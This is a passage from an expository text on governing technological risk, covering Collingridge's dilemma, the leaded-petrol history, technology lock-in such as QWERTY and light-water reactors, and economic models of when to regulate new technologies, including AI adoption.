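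Investment then makes the mistake harder to correct. After several good years, owners buy more boats. When catches return to normal, they ask for help, and the government subsidises them to save jobs, which keeps too many boats at sea. Ludwig and colleagues call this a ratchet. The obvious way to find the true limit is to fish less and see what happens, but the industry opposes this because it means a sure loss now for an uncertain gain later. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson treats this pressure towards optimism as a companion to Collingridge's dilemma. The pressure can prevent control even when people suspected the harm early.

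State scientists in California warned early on that sardine catches could not grow without limit, and they recommended an annual quota. The fishing industry found other scientists who said it was virtually impossible to overfish a species of the open sea. The fishery collapsed, and experts were still arguing over the cause in 1993.

Ludwig and colleagues concluded that governments should act before scientists agree, because calls for more research may only be a way to delay. The ecological economist Robert Costanza endorsed that principle in a reply, *Developing Ecological Research That Is Relevant for Achieving Sustainability*. Even scientific agreement does not guarantee action. In 1899 the soil scientist E. W. Hilgard warned that irrigation would leave salt in California's soil, as it had in ancient Sumer 3,000 years earlier. The science was good and the remedies were known, but his warning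 was ignored.

Their claim that people "inevitably" overexploit resources was too strong. In 2020 Hilborn himself led a study of fish stocks that supply about half of the world's marine catch, and found that on average they were increasing. The study covered stocks that scientists assess regularly, most of which are actively managed. Governments can resist the pressure towards optimism, though it is real.

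### Industry's evidence and manufactured doubt

A company usually knows more about its product than the regulator does, and it often pays for the safety research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined studies of drug and device trials and found that industry-funded trials reported favourable results about 27% more often than others. A sponsor can get favourable results without fraud by choosing a weak comparison drug, measuring the outcome most likely to look good or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished. Companies may also sponsor the more promising products, which would account for some of the gap.

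Some companies have gone further and paid to create doubt that their own scientists did not share. The tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo, "Doubt is our product". In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) checked forecasts that the oil company's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003, and found that 63–83% were accurate, depending on the method. In public, the company emphasised how uncertain climate science was.

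The tactic works because it imitates honest science, in which researchers question each other's results. If the law forbids regulation until harm is proven, a company can keep its product on sale without winning the argument, as long as the dispute stays unresolved. Companies are sometimes right that a fear is exaggerated, so a regulator cannot ignore everything they say. But it can fund its own research and require companies to publish all their results, including the unfavourable ones.

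### Firms that overlook the alternative

Companies can also miss developments that matter to their own future. Van der Duin and colleagues define "future technology myopia" as the tendency to overlook that a different technology may solve the same problem sooner. Their main example is Philips, which worked on making cathode-ray televisions thinner while another part of the company was developing liquid-crystal screens for displaying text. The television team did not see the newer screens as a rival. By the time thin cathode-ray sets were ready, liquid-crystal televisions had overtaken them.

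The evidence for future technology myopia is slight. A former research director estimated that the work cost about a billion euros, and the only other detailed case, carbon capture, is a prediction about a technology still in development. The pattern also concerns wasted investment rather than danger to the public. It matters for regulation because officials often ask a company whether a harmful product has a substitute, and a company with this myopia may sincerely but wrongly say no. The makers of leaded petrol did not have this excuse, because they had tested a substitute themselves.

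### Leaded petrol

Car engines of the early 1920s tended to "knock" because fuel in the cylinder ignited at the wrong moment. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors (GM), found that a small amount of tetraethyl lead prevented knocking. He and his colleagues knew that mixing alcohol into petrol also worked. But GM could patent the use of lead, whereas anyone could make alcohol.

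Physicians had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. *A "Gift of God"?* (1985), by the historians David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz, describes the first official warning about leaded gasoline. In October 1922, before the fuel went on sale, William Mansfield Clark of the US Public Health Service wrote to a superior that lead dust would probably hang in the air of busy streets. The service's pharmacology division replied that a study might take a year and suggested relying on the industry for data. When the surgeon general asked the industry about safety, Thomas Midgley of General Motors answered that it had considered the question seriously, although "no actual experimental data has been taken". Midgley spent part of that winter recovering from lead poisoning. Sales began in February 1923.

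GM then paid the US Bureau of Mines, a government agency, to expose animals to exhaust fumes. The bureau agreed not to publish its findings without approval from the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey had set up to sell the additive.

In late October 1924, five men died at Standard Oil's tetraethyl lead plant in New Jersey. Another 35 of the plant's 49 workers suffered tremors, hallucinations or other severe symptoms. Workers had also died at plants in Dayton, Ohio, and Deepwater, New Jersey. New York City, Philadelphia and the state of New Jersey banned leaded petrol. Within days of the deaths, the Bureau of Mines published its preliminary finding that exhaust from the fuel posed little danger to the public.

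The companies argued that the factory deaths were irrelevant to drivers, and they were partly right. The men had handled the concentrated liquid, while people in the street would breathe small amounts of lead in exhaust. Critics worried about the effects of those small amounts over many years. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted in 1925 that poisoning would develop so slowly that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. Henderson was describing the dilemma that Collingridge set out 55 years later, except that he already expected the harm.

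Ethyl suspended sales, and the surgeon general called a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925. Frank Howard, speaking for the company, called the additive an "apparent gift of God". Robert Kehoe, its medical adviser, argued against discarding such a valuable product on the basis of opinions. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading expert on industrial poisons, doubted that anyone could make a lead product safe. Kehoe opposed any ban without evidence of harm, while Hamilton and Henderson wanted evidence that the additive was safe before anyone sold it.

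The conference left the decision to a committee of experts, who examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers. In January 1926 the committee found no good grounds for a ban. It also said that its data were incomplete, that wider use might create new dangers and that longer exposure might cause less obvious disease. It urged the government to continue the research with public money. Sales resumed, and within ten years about 90% of American petrol contained lead.

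Ignorance explains part of that decision. In 1926 nobody had used the fuel for more than three years, and nobody knew that low levels of lead reduce children's intelligence. A permanent ban would have been hard to justify by Kehoe's standard. But the committee had identified the gap and recommended a way to fill it. The government did not fund the work, and for about four decades the industry paid for nearly all the research, most of it in Kehoe's laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. He maintained that lead was a natural part of the body and did no harm below about 80 micrograms per 100 millilitres of blood. US health authorities now investigate a child's exposure at 3.5 micrograms. The information problem cannot explain why officials left a question they had raised in 1922 to the industry, which had the most to lose from the answer.

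The geochemist Clair Patterson, who had no connection to the dispute, was measuring lead in rocks to calculate the age of the Earth when he found that modern lead contaminated almost everything he tested. In 1965 he estimated that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead. Kehoe and other industry scientists rejected the claim, but the government no longer depended on them alone.

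Even then, health was only one reason for removing the lead. Lead ruins catalytic converters, which American carmakers adopted in the 1970s to meet new limits on other pollutants, so the US Environmental Protection Agency required large filling stations to sell unleaded petrol from 1974. It also ordered refiners, on health grounds, to use less lead, and Ethyl fought that rule in court until 1976. Between 1976 and 1980 the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37%, closely following the fall in lead used in petrol. This convinced many remaining doubters, but officials could see the effect only because they had finally begun to reduce the exposure.

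The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996, and the European Union largely ended its sale in 2000. By then refineries and older cars in many poorer countries depended on the lead additive, and its makers had good reason to keep selling it there. In 2010 the chemical company Innospec pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying it. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, almost 99 years after Clark's letter.

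## Why a technology becomes harder to control as it spreads

Leaded petrol stayed on sale for decades after the first warnings, partly because refineries and older cars depended on the additive. Technologies become entrenched like this for several reasons. A government that wants to change one needs to know which reasons apply, because the same measures don't work against all of them.

### What holds a technology in place

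Money already spent on equipment can keep a technology in use after something better appears. Suppose a factory's old machine costs $60 to run for each tonne it makes, while a new type would cost $70 per tonne, $30 to run and $40 to buy. The owner keeps the old machine, but someone starting a factory today might choose the new type because they would have to buy either one. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, see nothing inefficient in this. The effect fades as old machines wear out, so a rule for new equipment costs much less than one that covers every existing machine.

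Network effects, which arise when a technology becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, do not fade in this way. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of track gauge, the distance between the rails. A gauge is worth more to a railway if connecting lines use it too. A railway that replaces its trains must still buy ones that fit its neighbours' track.

A technology may be hard to change because other technologies depend on it. Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) cites a 1915 complaint about the tiny wagons on British goods trains. Larger wagons would have been cheaper to run, but sidings and loading equipment at mines and ports fitted the small ones, and many of these belonged to other companies. Skills and habits also make change harder, because workers who have mastered one system lose time and income while they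 learn another.

A successful technology also creates jobs and profits, and the people who benefit will defend it and may turn regulation to their advantage. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) cites the economist George Stigler's argument that regulation often serves the regulated companies. An expensive licence, for example, can keep out a safer rival. Companies may also have legal rights. When Germany decided in 2011 to close its nuclear power stations early, their owners sued, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion.

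Competition can put whoever holds back first at a disadvantage. Suppose two companies have each developed a new home heater and could spend a year testing its safety.

| | Rival tests | Rival launches now |
|---|---|---|
| **Company tests** | Earns $50 million | Earns $20 million |
| **Company launches now** | Earns $70 million | Earns $40 million |

Each company earns more by launching now, whatever its rival does, so both launch and earn $40 million. Each would have earned $50 million if both had tested. A government can solve this by requiring both to test. States competing over a weapon have no government above them, so they need an agreement that each can trust the others to keep. Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge also saw a danger that competitors would concentrate on improving the same design and stop looking for alternatives.

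### Arthur's model of two competing technologies

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), Arthur showed how chance can decide which technology becomes entrenched. In his model, people arrive one at a time, choose technology A or technology B, and keep it. Each person is equally likely to be type R, who naturally prefers A, or type S, who prefers B. Both technologies improve as more people adopt them.

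In the following example, *a* is the number of people who have already chosen A, and *b* is the number who have chosen B.

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 10 + *a* | 7.5 + *b* |
| Type S | 7.5 + *a* | 10 + *b* |

At first each type follows its own preference. But an S will choose A if

7.5 + *a* > 10 + *b*, so *a* − *b* > 2.5.

Once either A or B is three adopters ahead, both types choose it and every new adopter extends its lead, a situation called lock-in.

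The order of arrival can decide the result. If three Rs arrive and then three Ss, all six choose A. If the same six people arrive with the Ss first, all six choose B. While the lead is between −3 and 3, the chance that A eventually wins is

(3 + A's lead) ÷ 6.

A's chance of taking the whole market is 50% at the start, 67% if the first adopter chooses it and 83% if the second does too. On average, lock-in occurs after nine adopters. Someone who knew every payoff could predict that one technology would win, but not which one.

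The winner may also be the worse technology. In another of Arthur's examples, all adopters are alike. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and B is worth 4, but B improves faster and would be worth more than A if each had more than 30 adoptions. If each adoption adds 0.1 to A's value or 0.3 to B's, the first 100 adopters would get a total of 1,495 if they all chose A and 1,885 if they all chose B. They still all choose A, because each compares only what the two technologies are worth at that moment.

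A government could correct this by paying people to choose B until B can compete on its own. The cost depends on when the government starts.

| People already using A | New adopters who need a subsidy | Total subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 63 |
| 50 | 37 | 207 |
| 100 | 54 | 435 |

Waiting until 100 people use A makes the change about seven times as expensive. If the subsidy is too small, people return to A as soon as it stops.

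These results hold only if payoffs keep rising with adoption. Arthur's counterexample is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive once engineers have used the best dam sites. Technologies whose costs rise in this way tend to share a market. Two technologies can also coexist if the benefits of adoption level off.

### The QWERTY dispute

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which typewriter makers adopted in the 1870s. Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that it survived because typists learned the layout that offices used, which gave offices a reason to keep buying it. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936. David repeated a claim from US Navy tests that a typist who switched to it would make up the cost of retraining within ten days.

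Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak. *Typing Errors* (1996), their article in Reason, describes the Navy's tests of the two keyboards. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%, while 18 given extra training on QWERTY improved by 28%. But the testers measured the Dvorak group's gain from its first score to its last, and the QWERTY group's from the average of its first four scores to the average of its last four. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the first four scores was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his keyboard, was the Navy's leading expert on such studies and reportedly ran the tests himself.

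A US government trial in 1956 found no benefit from switching from QWERTY to Dvorak. Typists needed about 100 hours of training just to regain their old speed (*Dvorak keyboard layout*), and the government kept QWERTY (Library of Congress, 2023). Dvorak's supporters have accused the man who ran that trial of bias too.

Other studies put Dvorak's speed advantage at about 2% to 6%. If 5% is right, someone who types for 20 hours a week would save about an hour a week and recover the 100 hours in two years. Someone who types for two hours a week would need 20 years. Most people therefore have good reason to keep QWERTY even if Dvorak is slightly better. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) argues that QWERTY was a deliberate design tied to its makers' intellectual-property strategy.

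Liebowitz and Margolis also have a theoretical objection. An early choice may persist without doing harm, turn out badly although nobody could have known better at the time, or be a mistake that was avoidable with the knowledge then available. They accept that the first two cases are common but doubt that markets often get stuck in the third, because someone who knows that B will be better can buy the rights to it and subsidise the early users. In Arthur's example, she would spend 63 to create an extra 390 for the first 100 adopters, and she could recover her money by charging later ones.

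They cite video recorders as evidence that an early lead can be lost. Sony's Betamax had almost no competition in the American market for nearly two years. VHS machines, which could record for longer, outsold it within months of their launch there in 1977.

This is a good reply to the claim that markets regularly choose the wrong product, but it doesn't resolve Collingridge's dilemma, which is about choices that looked reasonable, turned out badly and are now expensive to change. Buying and promoting the better technology also works only if its owner can charge for the advantage. Drivers would have paid more for a better engine, but few would have paid extra to protect other people's children from lead.

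### The light-water reactor

Nuclear reactors are a more important case than keyboards. In the 1950s engineers were developing several types. The light-water reactor uses ordinary water to cool its core and to slow the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. Canada worked on reactors that used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, while Britain and France built gas-cooled reactors with graphite cores. Today light-water reactors make up about 90% of the world's nuclear capacity.

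In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan traced this dominance to the US Navy. The Navy wanted a compact reactor for submarines and chose a light-water design. Its first nuclear submarine, the Nautilus, went to sea in 1955. The first large American nuclear power station, which opened at Shippingport in 1957, used a design adapted from one for an aircraft carrier. Light-water reactors need enriched uranium, but the United States already had enrichment plants for its weapons programme. In the 1960s, American companies sold complete power stations at fixed prices. They lost money on them but gained customers and experience. By the time other types were ready to compete, light water was far ahead. France gave up its own gas-cooled design in 1969.

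The history fits Arthur's model well, because a choice made for submarines determined which reactors many countries built on land. Cowan also claims that light water was probably an inferior technology, which is harder to establish. Canada's heavy-water reactors have worked well for decades, but Britain began building an advanced gas-cooled reactor at Dungeness in 1965 and got no electricity from it until 1983. Rival designs received less investment than light water, so we don't know how good they would have become.

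Cowan later modelled this difficulty. Each trial improves a technology and reveals how good it is, so people who choose whatever looks best today may learn too little about the alternatives. A planner who valued the information would pay for more trials of the rival designs early on. Trials of rival reactors would have been expensive, but cheaper than switching to another type after utilities had built dozens of them. When Americans became more worried about nuclear safety in the 1970s, regulators could order extra equipment for light-water reactors, but replacing the reactors with another type would have meant writing off billions of dollars.

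### Collingridge's marks of inflexibility

Nuclear power, one of Collingridge's own cases, has all four of his warning signs. A long lead time means years pass before anyone can see whether the decision was right. A large unit is useless if the builder stops halfway. High capital cost increases the loss if the project is abandoned. Special infrastructure, such as a plant for making reactor fuel, has little value if the technology fails. Collingridge called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its "control cost".

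The Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of American utilities, faced all of these problems. In the 1970s it began building five large reactors to meet a predicted rise in demand. Demand grew more slowly than expected, while costs rose sharply. It finished only one of the five and in 1983 defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds.

Suppose a utility expects to need 1,000 megawatts in ten years. It can build one large plant for $4 billion, or 20 small ones for $250 million each, at a rate of two a year. The small plants cost $5 billion in total, so the large one is cheaper if the forecast is right. But suppose the utility learns after five years that it will need only 500 megawatts. With the small plants, it can stop at ten, having spent $2.5 billion. With the large plant, it has spent $2 billion, has no electricity and must spend another $2 billion to get any.

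The small plants therefore cost $1 billion more if the forecast is right and $1.5 billion less if it is wrong. If *p* is the chance that it is wrong, they are cheaper on average when

1.5*p* > 1 × (1 − *p*), so *p* > 40%.

Collingridge distrusted such probabilities. When planners could not tell how expensive a mistake would be to correct, he advised them to choose options with low fixed costs.

His warning signs work best for a project with one owner. Technologies made of small, cheap units can be hard to control because so many companies and people handle them. *The missing link in nanomaterials governance* (Rafols, van Zwanenberg and colleagues, 2009) describes tiny particles of titanium dioxide used to make tiles and glass self-cleaning. A chemical company sells the particles to tile makers, who sell tiles to builders, and years later a householder drills into one. Any company along the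 way can stop using the material fairly cheaply, but no regulator can supervise all of them. Rafols and colleagues suggest influencing such technologies partly through their final uses, for example with housing regulations or public purchasing.

### Slow law and lost power

The "pacing problem" is that law tends to change more slowly than technology. The writer Larry Downes stated this as a law in 2009: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Adam Thierer, a critic of precautionary regulation, argues on the blog Technology Liberation Front that Collingridge's dilemma is largely a restatement of this problem, with more emphasis on how quickly people come to rely on new products.

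But a slow legislature can still have the power to act. Americans had been driving in large numbers for about half a century before federal rules required seat belts in new cars from 1968, and no state made adults wear them until 1984. By then the car was about as entrenched as a technology can be, and many people had died because of the delay, but the laws still worked. Seat belts now save around 15,000 American lives a year.

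Quick legal action can also fail to control a technology. Napster, a program for sharing music files, appeared in 1999. Record companies sued within months, and by July 2001 a court had forced the service to shut down. Its users moved to programs that had no central computer for a court to switch off.

The difference is easy to state with the two dates used earlier, K for when people know enough to intervene and C for their last chance to do so at reasonable cost. If lawmakers need D years to act, they succeed only when

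K + D ≤ C.

Suppose people learn of a harm in 2010 and can still fix it easily until 2020. A legislature that needs four years to act will be in time, but one that needs 12 will not. Faster procedures would help the slower legislature, but not if people learned of the harm only in 2025, when it was already too late for an easy fix.

Carvão and colleagues warn that regulating quickly also has risks, because detailed rules for a young technology may write early assumptions into law. Companies then invest in complying with those rules, and the rules become hard to change. Thierer expects societies to keep adapting as they have before, and does not think they are powerless.

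### Measuring entrenchment and reversing it

The number of users is a poor measure of how entrenched a technology is. Myspace had tens of millions of users and led Facebook at first, but most of them left within a few years because joining another site was free and their friends were moving too. W. Brian Arthur of the Santa Fe Institute cites Facebook's victory over Myspace as an example of how a company that gets ahead can lock in a market, but Myspace's earlier lead had not locked in its users.

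A better measure is the cost and time needed to move everyone to the best available substitute. Analysts can estimate these separately for each cause of entrenchment.

| Cause | What to measure | What can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk investment | Remaining life and value of existing equipment | Waiting for it to wear out, or paying the owners |
| Network effects | Share of users who must move before moving pays | A common switching date, or compatible products |
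| Dependent technologies | Number of other systems that need alteration, and the cost | A substitute that fits them |
| Skills and habits | Hours needed to regain the old level of performance | Paid training |
| Organised interests | Jobs and profits at risk, and who has them | Compensation, or a stake in the substitute |
| Legal rights | Years left on licences and contracts, and likely damages | Expiry or purchase |
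| Competition | What a firm or state loses by acting alone | A rule that binds all rivals |

Repeating the estimate every year or two would show how quickly the cost is rising. Nobody can know C exactly in advance, but a cost that doubles every year is a sign that C is close.

Newer products have replaced many entrenched technologies. Liebowitz and Margolis list several examples from computing, such as the operating system CP/M, which was replaced by DOS, and DOS itself, which was replaced by Windows. Those changes were comparatively easy because customers wanted the new product. But regulators often have to remove something that customers like, as governments did when they phased out CFCs.

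Sweden used a law to overcome lock-in that came almost entirely from a network effect. Arthur uses the side of the road as an example of lock-in, because once most drivers keep to one side, paying a few to change would be pointless. Swedes drove on the left, and about 83% of voters in a 1955 referendum wanted to keep doing so. Parliament approved a change to the right anyway in 1963, and the whole country switched early on the morning of 3 September 1967. Setting a single date made it safe for all drivers to switch together, when none would have gained by switching alone.

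Germany's nuclear power stations took longer to close because they were expensive plants with years of working life left. They supplied more than a fifth of the country's electricity in 2010, and the last three closed in April 2023. For some of those years Germany burned more coal than it would have if the closed reactors had kept running, and it also compensated their owners.

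## Whether to act early or wait

The fact that a technology will be expensive to change later is not enough reason to restrict it now. Early control also has drawbacks, even if the technology turns out to be harmless. The better choice depends on how likely the harm is, and on how bad it would be to restrict a harmless technology or to wait too long to control a harmful one.

### When early control is worth its cost

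Suppose a regulator must decide what to do about a new product, and p is the probability that it is harmful. Controlling it early costs B whether or not it is harmful, and prevents the harm. B includes the expense of complying with the rules and the benefits that people go without. If the regulator waits, she learns the truth. Waiting costs nothing if the product is harmless. If it is harmful, society pays C to control a product that is now entrenched, plus D for the damage done in the meantime. (C and D are costs here, not the date and the delay they stood for earlier.) The average cost of waiting is

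p(C + D),

so early control is cheaper when B < p(C + D), or

p > B ÷ (C + D).

If B is $20 million, C is $60 million and D is $40 million, the regulator should act early only if p is above 20%. At p = 10%, waiting costs $10 million on average and early control costs $20 million, so she should wait. But if D is $1 billion, waiting costs $106 million on average at the same p, and she should act early whenever p is above 1.9%.

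Her third option may be to wait but pay now to make the product easier to withdraw, for instance by keeping the older alternative in production. Suppose this costs $3 million and cuts C and D to $10 million each.

| Average cost at p = 10%, in $ million | Act early | Wait | Pay for flexibility, then wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 60, D = 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| C = 60, D = 1,000 | 20 | 106 | 5 if it cuts both C and D to 10, 104 if it cuts only C |

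In the first case flexibility is the best choice for any p between about 4% and 85%. Below that range the regulator should save the $3 million, and above it she should control the product at once. In the second case the best choice depends on whether flexibility also limits the damage, because a product that is easy to withdraw can still do $1 billion of harm before anyone withdraws it.

### What the rule leaves out

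Waiting does not always reveal whether a product is harmful, and when it does, it can take decades. People could not see most of the damage from DES until the daughters of women who took it had grown up. If a product does $10 million of damage a year, D is $40 million if people discover the harm after four years and $400 million if they discover it after 40. With B and C as before, the longer delay lowers the threshold for early control from 20% to about 4%.

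Early control may also fail. If it prevents the harm only half the time, and society still bears C and D the other half, the threshold doubles, from 20% to 40% in the first example. The rule also adds up costs without accounting for who bears them. A company may bear most of B, while children who breathe the exhaust bear most of D.

Collingridge would have objected to p itself, because he thought decisions about new technologies are made in ignorance. The regulator can partly avoid this difficulty by calculating the threshold first. She may be unable to tell a 5% risk from a 15% one, but if the threshold is 1.9% she doesn't need to, because both exceed it. This doesn't help with harms nobody has thought of, because they are missing from both p and D.

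### Option value

Under the rule, the regulator decides only once. Often she can decide again next year with better information, so it matters which choices she can reverse. Two economics papers established this point in 1974: Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. Henry's example was a motorway around Paris that threatened public forests.

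Suppose a road through a forest would bring a benefit of 5 in its first ten years. After that, it will be worth 50 if people turn out not to care much about the forest, and −40 if they do, and each is equally likely. Building now is worth

5 + ½(50) + ½(−40) = 10.

A planner who works only with averages will build now, because building ten years later would give her only ½(50) + ½(−40) = 5. But if she waits, she will find out how much people value the forest and can cancel the road if they value it highly. Waiting is therefore worth

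½(50) + ½(0) = 25.

Economists call the difference between 25 and 5 the quasi-option value, the value of keeping a choice open when you expect to learn something. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives investors the corresponding rule that they should commit only when delay costs more than the expected value of the information it would bring. Here delay costs 5, and the information is worth 20 because it gives the planner a one-in-two chance of avoiding a loss of 40.

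Later economists found exceptions to the irreversibility effect when a planner can choose how much to build, not just whether to build. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to accept less now in exchange for more later.

Option value can favour either early control or waiting, because a technology's harms and a ban can both be permanent. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) explains why waiting is valuable to companies when they cannot recover what they spend. The same applies to a rule that makes every factory buy new equipment. A ban can also be hard to reverse because engineers who lose their jobs will move to other work, and because laws tend to stay in force. According to *The negative feedback loop that could "doom" AI*, the American law on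 environmental reviews, in effect since 1970, went decades with little effort to improve it, although its drawbacks were obvious almost from the start. The regulator has to judge which mistake would be harder to undo. A five-year restriction that lapses unless lawmakers renew it keeps more options open than either a permanent ban or unrestricted sale.

### Learning from time and learning from use

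Waiting is valuable only if people learn something in the meantime, and economists who have modelled AI regulation disagree about how that learning happens. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that people learn of the danger simply as time passes, however few use the technology. In their model, every sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some sectors that have switched cannot go back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become.

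Their illustrative example starts with a 20% chance that a disaster will ever come. If one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology then cannot give it up. The yearly damage in each sector is between one and five times what the sector produces. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. If μ is the initial probability and λ the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive, the probability after t years without one is

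μe^(−λt) ÷ (μe^(−λt) + 1 − μ).

The table applies their rule for the best rate of adoption to two versions of the new technology, one that grows by 2.6% a year and one that grows by 3.8%. The old technology grows by 2% a year.

| Years without a disaster | Probability that one is still to come | Best share of sectors using it, 2.6% growth | Best share, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | None | Under 1% |
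| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | All | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | All | All |

Adoption is slow at first and then speeds up. Surprisingly, a more capable technology should eventually spread more slowly than a less capable one, for two reasons. It does more damage if it goes wrong, and when most of its benefits lie in the distant future, a few years of delay lose only a small part of the total. The second reason is less convincing to someone who is ill today and would have been cured without the delay. The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than what the new technology produces.

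Companies in the model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A tax set separately for each sector could correct this. A single tax could not stop the wrong sectors from adopting first, as when a social media company profits from disinformation that harms everyone else. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest letting low-risk sectors adopt freely and making high-risk ones wait. They advise caution in interpreting their conclusions. The 40 to 60 years should not be taken as a forecast, because the starting probability is double a survey estimate of existential risk from AI.

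Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes the assumption about learning and gets nearly the opposite result. Suppose a product brings a benefit of 10 in each of two years and does 50 of damage a year if it is harmful. If nobody expects to learn anything, it is worth using only when p is below 20%. Now suppose that using it widely in the first year would reveal any harm, and that people could then stop. Ignoring interest, the expected value is

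(10 − 50p) + 10(1 − p) = 20 − 60p,

which is positive for any p below 33%. At 30%, society loses 5 on average in the first year and gains 7 in the second. Waiting would teach it nothing.

Gans compares how much people should use a technology in the first period with how much they should use it if they could not learn. An optimist here is someone who expects the benefits to exceed the damage on average.

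| | People can stop using it | People cannot stop using it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm appears only in use | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists may adopt faster |
| Laboratories can find the harm | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists make no change |

Both assumptions are right about some harms. Chemists could have studied lead in exhaust without selling any leaded petrol, but laboratory experiments could not have shown how millions of people would behave once they owned cars. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small experiments while people can still limit the damage. Such experiments work well for common harms that appear quickly, but they usually miss rare ones. Looking for a rare harm by selling the product widely means injuring people.

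*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. It assumes that a company may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others, and that nobody can reverse the technology's spread. Under these assumptions, the regulator's best protection against the worst case is a speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may spread in each period, which she adjusts as evidence arrives. She doesn't need to know what the company knows, because if it sees bad signs and moves more slowly than the cap allows, society can still stop further spread. But to set the cap she needs her own estimates of benefit and harm, which a regulator of a new technology usually lacks.

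*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) recommends a fixed tax on risky research and a strict limit on experiments. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles find that taxes alone are not enough, because the regulator cannot see how risky developers believe their products to be. They propose that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a restricted trial, and after any trial decide whether to release the product or withdraw it.

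Delay can also increase risk. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models companies developing AI that could cause a catastrophe. In his illustrative figures, each extra month of safety research reduces the danger still ahead by about 8%, but also adds a month of exposure to existing systems. If nobody learns anything about safety during the delay, it only adds exposure. A government that postpones a decision should therefore be able to say who will use the time and what they will try to learn.

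### Precaution and permissionless innovation

Governments adopted the best-known version of the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under it, they should not postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible threats because they lack full scientific certainty. Some supporters would also require companies to show that a product is safe before selling it, as Alice Hamilton wanted for leaded petrol. In European law, a principle of proportionality limits how expensive precautionary measures can be.

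Supporters of precaution expect governments to underestimate D. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* says that the costs of prevention are usually visible, immediate and clearly assigned to someone, while those of inaction are vaguer and come later. According to PreventionWeb, the second volume adds that people now adopt new technologies faster and in more countries, so a harm may spread before anyone understands it. The agency's chapter *More or less precaution?* also criticises scientists who wait for very strong evidence before accepting that something causes harm.

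Adam Thierer defends the opposite view, which he calls permissionless innovation. Winter and Bullock write in *Radical Optionality* that, for AI, this would mean the government only enforces existing laws and encourages voluntary standards. Thierer thinks people underestimate B, because nobody misses a product that a rule kept from being invented. He also expects C and D to be moderate, since people adapt and courts can punish harm afterwards. Gans cites some evidence for a hidden B, a study by Galasso and Luo that found patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability law.

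The two sides also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof, which in effect sets the value of p at which a regulator acts. If critics must show that harm is more likely than not, she acts only when p is above 50%, and that threshold is right only when B is half of C + D. In the example where D is $1 billion, she would do nothing at p = 49%, even though waiting would cost about $519 million on average and control would cost only $20 million. If companies must instead show that p is below 1%, she would restrict the product in the first example at p = 5%, spending $20 million to avoid an average loss of $5 million.

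The burden of proof should be light for those who warn of a large and permanent harm, and heavier for those who want an expensive rule against a small one. Moderates on each side accept much of this. Proportionality already requires governments to consider B, and Thierer allows precaution against harms that are probable, immediate and catastrophic. The moderates still disagree about dangers that are catastrophic but uncertain.

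### Counting false alarms

Critics of precaution say that it leads governments to regulate many dangers that don't exist. When the European Environment Agency prepared its first volume, it asked industry representatives for examples and received none that it considered suitable. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner (2013), in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 alleged false alarms by searching the literature and interviewing experts. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk was not real.

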